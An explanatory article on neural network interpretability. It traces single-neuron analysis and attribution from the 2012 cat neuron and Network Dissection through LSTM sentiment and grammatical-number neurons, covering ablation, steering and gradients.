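# Reading single neurons and attributing outputs: from the cat neuron and integrated gradients to language models

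## Neurons, gradients and the two questions they answer

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers using a large set of adjustable values called weights. An automatic training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. Anyone with access to a trained network can inspect every weight and record every intermediate result, but the numbers have no labels explaining what they mean, and a large language model contains billions of them. Interpretability is the study of what such networks have learned and why they produce their outputs.

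Two of the oldest approaches to interpreting neural networks are still in use. In the first, researchers pick a single unit inside the network, called a neuron, and look for a human concept that matches it. A famous early example is the "cat neuron" of 2012, which responded to pictures of cat faces. In the second, called attribution, they take one output and divide the credit for it among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt. The best-known attribution method is integrated gradients, from 2017. Researchers developed both approaches on image networks and now apply them to language models, often in the same experiment.

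### How a network computes

The input to a network is a list of numbers. For an image, these are the red, green and blue values of each pixel. For text, they form a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each word or piece of a word. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of earlier layers, and the last layer produces the output, for instance one score for each kind of object that might be in the picture.

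Much of the computation happens in small units that all do the same sort of arithmetic. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The simplest is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers of these units would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, in which each input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. For example, "not" could never change what "good" contributes.

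A neuron is one of these hidden units, so called because they lie between the input and the output. Its activation is the number it produces on a given input. A neuron "fires" when its activation is far from its resting value, which is zero for a ReLU neuron.

### Where the neurons are

Convolutional networks, the usual kind of image network, run the same detectors at every position in an image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents the activations of one layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel, or detector. Strictly, a neuron is one cell of the cube, which is one detector at one position. But people often use "neuron" to mean the whole channel, since its cells share their weights and differ only in position. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill* about what the units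 of an image classifier respond to, visualize whole channels.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, such as a word or character. At each step, it computes a new vector, called the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the next item. A neuron here is one entry of the hidden state. Each neuron has a new activation at every step, so a researcher can colour each character in a passage by how strongly one neuron activates on it and look for a pattern.

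Current language models are transformers, and their neurons need more explanation. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token position a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the now standard account of what happens next. Every layer adds its results to this vector, which they call the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. It is a running sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far, and later layers take their input from it. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and then an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. If x is the stream at one position,

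x after the layer = x before + attention output + MLP output.

The neurons are in the middle of the MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

Some authors use the word more broadly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) counts any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron, so a layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google, has 768 of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) restricts the term to the units in the middle of the MLP, measured after the nonlinearity. The narrower sense suits transformers better. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream,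 along with all the weights that touch it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the stream's individual dimensions have no special status. The neurons in the MLP do, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the result. This gives some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something, but doesn't guarantee it.

### One transformer neuron, step by step

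A neuron's input vector, bias and output vector are fixed once training ends. Each vector has as many entries as the residual stream. At each token position, the neuron does the following.

1. It reads the stream. The network multiplies the stream by the input vector entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is large when the stream points in the same direction as the input vector.
2. It produces one number. The network adds the bias and applies the nonlinearity, and the result is the activation.
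3. It writes to the stream. The network multiplies the output vector by the activation and adds the product to the stream.

Take a stream of three dimensions in place of several thousand, with the value (2, 0, 1). Let the input vector be (1, −1, 0), the bias −0.5 and the output vector (0, 0, 2). The first step gives 2. The second gives ReLU(2 − 0.5) = 1.5. The third adds 1.5 × (0, 0, 2) = (0, 0, 3), which leaves the stream at (2, 0, 4). (Real models also rescale the stream before each layer reads it.) Biases aside, the output of a whole MLP layer is just the sum of these contributions, one for each neuron, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes it out:

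MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ its output vector. The prompt changes only the activations. Whatever a neuron does to the rest of the model directly, it does by adding more or less of one fixed vector.

The output vector can directly raise or lower the scores of particular next words, because after the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It can also change what neurons in later layers read. The output vector need not resemble the input vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the two in 12 language models. Some neurons detect a direction in the stream and add more of it, some detect a direction and subtract it, and others write something unrelated to what they read. In all 12 models, the typical neuron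 tended to add in the early layers and subtract in the last ones. So a neuron that fires on evidence that the next word is "review" may well be making "review" less likely, and a list of the texts on which it fires would not reveal this.

Most of the models that researchers now study, Llama and Gemma among them, use a slightly more complicated neuron. It has two input vectors, a "gate" and a "linear input", and so reads two numbers from the stream. In the common version, SwiGLU, the activation is

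a = Swish(gate reading) × linear reading,

where Swish is a smoothed ReLU that dips a little below zero for small negative inputs. The second factor can have either sign. A gated neuron can therefore fire strongly in the positive or the negative direction, and in the second case it subtracts its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, distinguish four combinations of signs and report that these sometimes have quite different functions. Anyone who asks what a gated neuron responds to may need more than one answer.

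### Gradients, ablation and steering

Recording activations shows when a neuron fires. To find out whether the firing matters, we need to know how the output would change if the activation were different, and there are three common tools for this.

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one number in the network changes very slightly and everything that depends on it updates. The number can be a pixel, an activation or a weight. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all of them at once, so gradients take little compute even in very large models. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the simplest estimate of a neuron's effect, which is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation. Otherwise it can mislead, because a gradient only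 describes changes near the current value. For example, a ReLU with an input of −3 has a gradient of zero because its output stays at zero when the input rises to −2.9, but raising the input to 3 would raise the output to 3.

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and then running the rest of the network as usual. If the output changes, the neuron was contributing to it. Zero is simpler but may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the average. An unchanged output is only weak evidence that the neuron doesn't contribute, because other neurons may do the same job. Ablating neurons in groups would show whether they do, but a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, too many to try.

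Steering goes further by setting activations to chosen values, or adding a chosen vector to the stream, to push the output toward a particular result. Arora and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of a single neuron by factors between 0 and 2. On most of the questions, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Such steering is good evidence that a unit influences the output. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it does not by itself explain how the model normally produces the behaviour, since the push may work through pathways the model would not otherwise use.

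### The two questions

Researchers study single neurons to learn what a unit responds to and what it does across many inputs. They use attribution to find which parts of a particular input produced a particular output. *Feature Visualization* made much the same distinction in 2017, and noted that terms were so unsettled that some authors had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

The neuron question is about one part of the network and covers every input on which that part might fire. A good answer is a description that a person can put in words and test on new text. Barez and colleagues set out three conditions for such an answer, using the example of a neuron for "blue". Its activation should be large whenever the current word is "blue", it should be close to zero otherwise, and changing it should move the model's output towards or away from blue things. Observation can establish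 the first two conditions, but the third needs an intervention, which people have often skipped. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used steering to check machine-written descriptions of units in language models. The descriptions were based on the inputs that activated each unit, and they failed to capture what the unit did to the output.

The attribution question is how much each part of one input contributed to one output. The answer is a list of scores, one for each pixel or word, and it applies only to that input and output. A different photograph of the same dog gets a different list. The scores also don't show which features of those pixels the network used. If the pixels around a labrador's ears score highly, the network may have used the shape of the ears or only the texture of the fur.

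Researchers can also compute attribution scores for neurons inside the network instead of for parts of the input. This combines the two approaches, but the two questions remain separate. Sajjad and colleagues observe that these scores identify which neurons mattered for a prediction, but not what concepts those neurons have learned. Conversely, a neuron may respond to negation across a million sentences without affecting the model's prediction for the sentence being studied.

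### A two-word example

A network with one hidden neuron is enough to show the difference. Suppose it scores how favourable a phrase is and takes notice of only two words. Let g be 1 if "good" is present and 0 if not, and let n be the same for "not". The output is

F = g − 2·ReLU(g + n − 1).

The first term carries "good" directly to the output, much as the residual stream carries a token's vector past the MLP. The ReLU is the neuron, with input weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. Its output weight is a single number, −2, instead of a vector.

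| Words present | g | n | Neuron's activation | Output F | Output with the neuron set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" and "good" | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The neuron question has a complete answer here. The neuron fires only on "not good" and subtracts 2 from the score, which turns praise into criticism. Ablation and steering both confirm this effect on the score. Setting the activation to zero raises the score for "not good" from −1 to +1 and leaves the other three rows unchanged. Forcing the activation to 1 when only "good" is present lowers the score from 1 to −1. Replacing the activation with its average over the four rows, 0.25, gives a less clear result, because the score for "not good" rises to 0.5 but each of the other three scores falls by 0.5.

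The description of the neuron, though complete, does not answer the attribution question of how much of the network's −1 score for "not good" is due to each word. On its own, "good" raises the score by 1 and "not" leaves it at zero. Together they bring it below zero, through a neuron that fires only when both are present. "Good" therefore raises the score by one route and helps to lower it by another. Giving each word a single number requires a rule for dividing their joint effect, and the description does not include one.

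## The cat neuron and other detectors in image networks, 2009–2018

The idea that one neuron might stand for one concept comes from brain research. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow proposed that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. The extreme version of this idea is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only when a person sees their grandmother. The neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin coined the phrase around 1969, and at first people mostly used it as a joke and a straw man.

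Later recordings made it look less absurd. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) described neurons in the medial temporal lobe that fired for strikingly different pictures of the same person or thing. The most famous one responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and landmarks. But according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, this neuron did not fire when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt, and it did fire for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

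With fewer than a hundred pictures, it is hard to know what else a neuron might respond to. Researchers who study artificial networks can test the same neuron on millions of images and can also compute an image that makes it fire.

### Activation maximization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called this second technique activation maximization. They looked for the input x* that gives the highest activation h(x) among all inputs of a fixed overall size:

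x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

The procedure starts from random pixels and computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to each pixel. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation, rescales their values to the permitted overall magnitude, and repeats until the activation stops rising. Without the limit on magnitude, scaling up the pixel values could keep raising the activation.

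Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned from handwritten digits or from 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For a neuron in the third layer, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same picture. This surprised them, because the neuron's activation is a complicated function of the pixels and different starts could easily have led to different pictures. Each picture also mostly activated only the neuron they had made it for, not the others in the layer.

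The technique became a standard way to illustrate what a neuron responds to. But it finds only the input that activates the neuron most strongly. It doesn't show what else activates the neuron, or whether the rest of the network uses the neuron's output.

### The cat neuron

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) asked whether a network could develop a face detector from unlabeled images. They cited the grandmother neuron as their inspiration. They trained the network on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, at 200 by 200 pixels.

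Their network was a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, and a sparse one also pays a penalty for having many units active at once. (The sparse autoencoders that researchers now use on language models work on another network's activations instead of on pixels.) It had a billion adjustable weights, and training took 1,000 machines three days. The network repeated the same stage three times, and each stage had three steps:

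1. Filter units each computed a weighted sum over a small region, which was 18 by 18 pixels in size. Unlike a convolutional network, this one did not share weights between positions.
2. Pooling units each combined a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of filter units, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A pooling unit therefore gives much the same output whichever of its filters responds.
3. A normalization step adjusted each value relative to its neighbours.

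Training chose the weights of each stage to make the following quantity small, added up over all the images:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²).

Here x is the input to the stage, W₁ᵀx is the list of filter responses, and W₂ turns those responses back into an attempted copy of x. The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)² adds up the squared responses of the filters in pool j. Neither term is specific to faces or cats. ε is a small constant, and λ, the weight of the penalty, was 0.1. The square root makes the penalty smaller when two active filters share a pool. If each responds with a value of 1, the penalty is about 1.4 when they share a pool and 2 when they don't, ignoring ε and λ. Training therefore tends to put similar filters in the same pool, so that the pooling unit's output changes little when the image changes slightly.

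After training, Le and colleagues searched the network for detectors. Their face test had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation on these images, using each threshold to separate faces from other images. The neuron's score was its accuracy at the best threshold. They repeated the procedure with 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, and with human bodies.

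| Method | Faces | Cat faces | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

These figures come from one table in the paper. The text gives slightly different ones for cats, 74.8% for the best neuron and 67.2% for the best filter. The "linear filter" is a simple template chosen from 100,000 random patches of the training images. Le and colleagues scored every test image by its similarity to each patch and kept the patch and threshold that worked best.

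The cat neuron was a much weaker detector than its fame suggests, getting about one image in four wrong. Compared with always answering "no", it reduced errors by a little over a quarter, and the face neuron reduced them by nearly half. Still, both clearly beat the best template, and one control shows that the face neuron's accuracy came from the faces in the videos. When Le and colleagues retrained the network without the images in which a standard face-detection program found a face, the best neuron scored only 72.5%, slightly below the best template. The face neuron also kept responding when they shifted, rescaled or turned the faces, though they tested each kind of change on just ten faces.

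The accuracy figures are slightly inflated because Le and colleagues chose both the neuron and the threshold on the same images they used to report the score. The effect is probably small, since they selected the best neuron of the untrained network in the same way, and it scored only one or two points above always answering "no".

A bigger gap is that the paper didn't show that the network used the cat neuron for anything. Le and colleagues didn't ablate or steer it. They added classifiers on top of the network and retrained all of it to sort ImageNet photographs into about 22,000 categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, against a previous best of 9.3%. But the same network reached 13.6% without the unsupervised training, so most of the improvement didn't come from learning on unlabelled images. The unsupervised training added the other 2.2 percentage points, but this result doesn't show whether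 the cat neuron contributed.

### Are neurons better than random mixtures?

A sceptic could also doubt that individual neurons were the right thing to study. A layer with 256 neurons produces 256 numbers for each image. A researcher could just as well multiply each number by a random weight, add the results, and study the total as if it were a neuron. Researchers call such a mixture a random direction in the layer's activation space. If random directions are as easy to name as neurons, a neuron's name is little evidence of how the network has organized what it learned.

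In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions in the space of activations. They took images that the network had not seen in training and picked out those that most activated a single neuron, then those with the highest total for a random direction. In a digit classifier, one neuron's top images shared a rounded lower stroke, while those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning for images, gave similar results on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual neurons.

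However, they judged the pictures by eye, and it is easy to find something in common among a few similar images. They also looked only at the few top-ranked images, which, as they pointed out, shows little about the rest of the inputs.

The same paper is better known for introducing adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but in a way that makes a network give the wrong answer. The networks fooled by such images included the one from Le and colleagues, with a car classifier added on top. So a layer can tolerate large, natural changes such as rotation and still be fragile to tiny, deliberately designed ones.

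### Naming neurons systematically

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined all the units in several layers of a network, rather than a handful of striking examples. (In these studies, a "unit" is a whole channel.) The network had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any object labels.

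To find which part of an image a unit responded to, Zhou and colleagues covered small squares of the image one at a time, about 5,000 in all, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They then showed crowd workers the relevant regions of the 60 images that activated the unit most. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, an object and so on. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, and later layers had more for objects.

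The last convolutional stage had 256 units. Fifteen of them detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, with each lamp unit tuned to a particular type. These units differ from grandmother cells because several of them detect the same kind of object. Another 115 units did not detect objects.

Zhou and colleagues also had some evidence that objects mattered to the network. They removed parts of a correctly classified picture one at a time, always choosing the part whose loss lowered the score least, until the network got the scene wrong. In 87% of bedroom pictures, the bed was among the last things left. The number of units that detected an object also correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared in photographs (0.54). The network seems to have developed object detectors because they helped it classify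 scenes. However, testing whether the bed unit mattered would require ablating that unit rather than removing the bed from the picture.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the crowd workers with a calculation. They assembled images in which people had already marked the pixels for more than a thousand concepts, from "red" to "cat" to "kitchen". For each unit, they did the following.

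1. They found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images.
2. They marked the regions of each image where the activation was above the threshold.
3. They compared these regions with the pixels that people had marked for a concept. The score is the area where the two overlap, divided by the area that either of them covers.
4. They called the unit a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04.

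This cut-off is low, since two regions of equal size meet it if they share about 8% of their area. High scores are hard to reach for large objects, though, because the unit's region covers so few positions. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how networks compare with each other. They also asked people to judge the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that had a clear theme, compared with 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, mostly because the list of concepts had few words for simple shapes and textures.

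With an automatic score, Bau and colleagues could repeat the comparison with random directions on a large scale. They replaced the 256 units in that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures formed a rotation, which loses no information, so the next layer could undo it and produce the same outputs as before. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if random directions matched concepts as easily as neurons do. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation. The longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also found a large drop in versions of AlexNet trained on other data.

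This is the best evidence from the period that individual neurons are special. It fits the earlier argument that the nonlinearity makes a network's concepts somewhat more likely to line up with its neurons. It doesn't necessarily conflict with what Szegedy and colleagues saw, because the top few images for a random direction may well look alike even if the direction doesn't correspond to any nameable object across a whole dataset.

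The same paper also shows that a network can work well without many readable neurons. Adding batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. AlexNet-style networks trained without human labels, for instance by colouring in black-and-white photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. So training without labels did not typically produce readable object neurons like the ones Le and colleagues found.

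*Network Dissection* can only find concepts on its list, and it ignores the 99.5% of each unit's activations that fall below its threshold. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that lower activations also matter to the network's decisions, and that changing the threshold changes the explanation. A label such as "lamp" may therefore fit a unit's strongest activations but misdescribe much of what the unit does.

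### Does the network need its selective neurons?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran the ablation experiment that had been missing. First they measured how strongly each unit favours one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that fires only for cats scores 1.

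Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network did on test images. They used zero because replacing activations with their averages did more damage in these networks. If selective units matter most, removing them should do the most damage. In a small digit classifier, the correlation between selectivity and damage was near zero (0.095). In a convolutional network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They warned that studying highly selective units, or computing the ideal input for a unit, may be misleading.

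Morcos and colleagues tested only selectivity for a whole class, which they noted is different from selectivity for a concept. A wheel detector responds to cars, lorries and bicycles, so it scores low on their index although it has a clear meaning. Most of the detectors in the two earlier studies were of this kind. Some evidence suggests that such units do matter. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes an experiment by Ukita (2018) in which ablating units tuned to lines at a particular angle reduced accuracy more than ablating units with weaker tuning.

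Redundancy is another problem for these ablations. If fifteen units detect buildings, the network can probably do without any one of them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) discuss a follow-up study in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that removed many units together and found that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Averaging over all test images also hides effects, since losing a unit that helps only to recognize cats would barely change the average over a thousand classes.

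Leavitt and Morcos avoided some of these problems by changing the training instead of the trained network. They added a term to the training objective that discouraged class selectivity. They found that class-selective units are not necessary, and that in some cases learning them makes a network worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important in the first passes through the training data.

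### An alternative to neurons

Even if neurons are easier to name than random directions, other directions might be better still. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most from image to image. The first component captures as much of the variation as any single direction can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left.

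In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variation, while it takes 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. This comparison favours principal components by construction, because they are defined to capture as much variation as possible. Dey and colleagues' other two tests are more informative. In most layers, removing the components with the most variation reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the most. They also showed 22 people two rows of the same image patches, one ordered from low to high along a neuron or component and the other in random order, and asked which row changed smoothly. In every layer, people did better on average with components than with neurons.

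The newer study doesn't contradict Bau and colleagues' finding that AlexNet's neurons were more interpretable than random directions, because it compares neurons with directions chosen to fit the data. Bau and colleagues also used "interpretable" to mean matching a word on a list, while the newer study uses it to mean changing in a way that people can follow.

The experiments on image networks therefore support a fairly modest version of the original idea. Training aligns some neurons with things people can name, far more often than chance would, and the name is a reasonable guide to what activates the neuron most. But the name is a poor guide to how much the network depends on that neuron, and it may not cover everything that activates the neuron strongly. For example, researchers later found a neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

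## Single neurons in recurrent language models, 2015–2019

A network that reads text one character at a time has to retain information about what came earlier. To predict a closing quotation mark, for example, it must keep track of whether a quotation is open. Researchers who moved from images to text therefore looked for neurons that stay active over a stretch of text, as well as neurons that fire on particular words.

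### Neurons for quotations and line lengths

Most recurrent language models of this period were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), in which each neuron has a memory value c. At every step, the network computes a candidate value g between −1 and 1, and three "gates" between 0 and 1, for each neuron. It then updates the neuron as follows:

new c = f × old c + i × g,

output = o × tanh(new c),

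where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value remains, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o sets how much the rest of the network receives. With f at 1 and i at 0, the memory value stays the same indefinitely. It is easy to design a quotation neuron by hand: open the input gate at the first quotation mark, hold the value, and clear it at the second mark.

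Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained small LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) or of the Linux kernel's source code (6.2 million). They coloured passages by the value of one neuron at a time. One neuron was on only inside quotations. Another started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the line ended. In the code models, they found neurons for comments, for the conditions of "if" statements and for depth of indentation. Training only passed gradients back through 100 characters, yet the quotation neuron stayed on through a quotation of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it developed on shorter quotations and then generalized.

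The evidence for these neurons is pictures of selected examples, with no ablations. A separate comparison does show that the networks tracked this kind of information. The LSTM predicted line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters, much better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters. But the line-length neuron may not have been the only one responsible.

### The sentiment neuron

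Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. A reader has to infer this, whereas quotation marks are visible in the text. Their model was a variant of the LSTM with one layer of 4,096 neurons. They trained it for a month on four graphics processors to predict the next byte (usually one character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews, totalling 38 billion bytes. This step used no sentiment labels.

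OpenAI's researchers tested whether the trained model was useful for classifying sentiment. They ran each labelled review through it, recorded the 4,096 memory values after the last character, and applied tanh to them. They then trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to decide between positive and negative. The training included an L1 penalty, proportional to the absolute size of each weight, which drives the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (OpenAI, 2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few neurons, and that one of them was highly predictive by itself.

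On film reviews from the website IMDB, the final values of this neuron formed separate peaks for positive and negative reviews. A single threshold between them classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took this gap of 0.58 percentage points as a sign that the neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. It was a far better detector than the cat neuron. A strong earlier method trained on labelled reviews had reached 91.87%, and the best result at the time was 94.09%.

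The neuron's value changes as the text goes on. In one review containing the words "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it dropped after "lost" and dropped further at the end of the sentence.

Radford and colleagues also steered the model by holding the neuron at +1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote new reviews. At +1, the reviews included "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, "A waste of time and money." The negative reviews sometimes contained favourable sentences, such as "Great little item." They thought this might reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. They printed a handful of random samples for each setting but did not measure how often the steering worked. Still, the samples are reasonable evidence that the neuron influences what the model writes, which nobody had shown for the cat neuron.

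### Reading sentiment without the sentiment neuron

If one neuron held nearly all the information about sentiment, a classifier trained without it should do badly. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training new classifiers on the same model's memory values, with and without the neuron.

| Test set | All 4,096 neurons | Sentiment neuron alone | All but the sentiment neuron |
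|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Customer reviews (Amazon) | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on one test set accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 neurons and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers did better on the Stanford sentences than the sentiment neuron alone. They had 100 neurons to use rather than one, and the sentiment neuron is still a very compact summary. But the claim that it held almost all the information was wrong, because the other neurons held nearly all of it too.

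In another of their tests, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, and the accuracy of the classifier with all the neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Averaging each neuron over the whole sentence, instead of taking its final value, kept accuracy at 89.13%. The final memory values therefore depend heavily on the most recent words. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment neuron as an estimate of local sentiment, although the test did not isolate that neuron.

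Donnelly and Roegiest called their experiment an ablation, but they removed the sentiment neuron only from the classifier's inputs and left the language model unchanged. Their results show that sentiment can be read from other neurons, but not whether the model would still write coherent praise or complaint with this neuron set to zero. Radford and colleagues' steering doesn't show that either, because a neuron can influence the output without being necessary for it.

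### Decodable and used information

A concept is decodable from a neuron if the neuron's activation alone is enough to tell whether the concept is present. The network uses the neuron for that concept if changing the activation changes the output accordingly. A concept can be decodable from a neuron that the network doesn't use for it. For example, the two-word network has one neuron, which fires only on "not good". Suppose we add a second neuron with the same input weights and bias, but an output weight of zero. The phrase is perfectly decodable from either neuron, but the score changes only when we set the original to zero.

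Real networks have less clear-cut cases, in which several neurons carry the same information and each affects the output a little. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes something like this in GPT-2 small, a later transformer, where several neurons add to or subtract from one shared sentiment direction.

### Two neurons for singular and plural

Grammar is a cleaner test than sentiment because the right answer is rarely in doubt. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", not the nearer noun "cars". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 neurons, trained on Wikipedia. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns and checked whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher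 probability than the wrong one. Then they set each of the 1,300 neurons to zero in turn and repeated the test.

Two neurons stood out, number 776 and number 988. In the table, "little change" means a fall of less than 10%.

| Start of sentence | Intact model | Neuron 776 at zero | Neuron 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy near the car" | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| "the boy near the cars" | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
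| "the boys near the car" | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| "the boys near the car**s**" | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

Neuron 776 matters only for plural subjects and neuron 988 only for singular ones. When the two nouns differ in number, removing the relevant neuron lowers the model's accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing. This is much stronger evidence than a picture of activations because it shows that the model's answer depends on the neuron.

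Each number neuron's input gate opens for a subject of the grammatical number it tracks and mostly closes afterwards, while its forget gate stays near 1 until the verb. Lakretz and colleagues also found a third neuron, number 1150, whose activation rises after the subject and drops right after the verb. Its unusually strong connections to both number neurons push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so it seems to control when they keep the number they have stored. The evidence for this is weaker, since it comes from the size of the connections and from ablating a group of syntax-related neurons together.

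A linear classifier could also identify the subject's number from the rest of the network, without neurons 776 and 988, for several words. But once the second noun appeared, its answer switched to that noun's number. In simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", this short-range information is enough, and removing any single neuron made little difference. Removing ten short-range neurons together did reduce accuracy, by more than removing random groups of the same size. So how much the model depends on a neuron can vary from sentence to sentence, even for the same concept.

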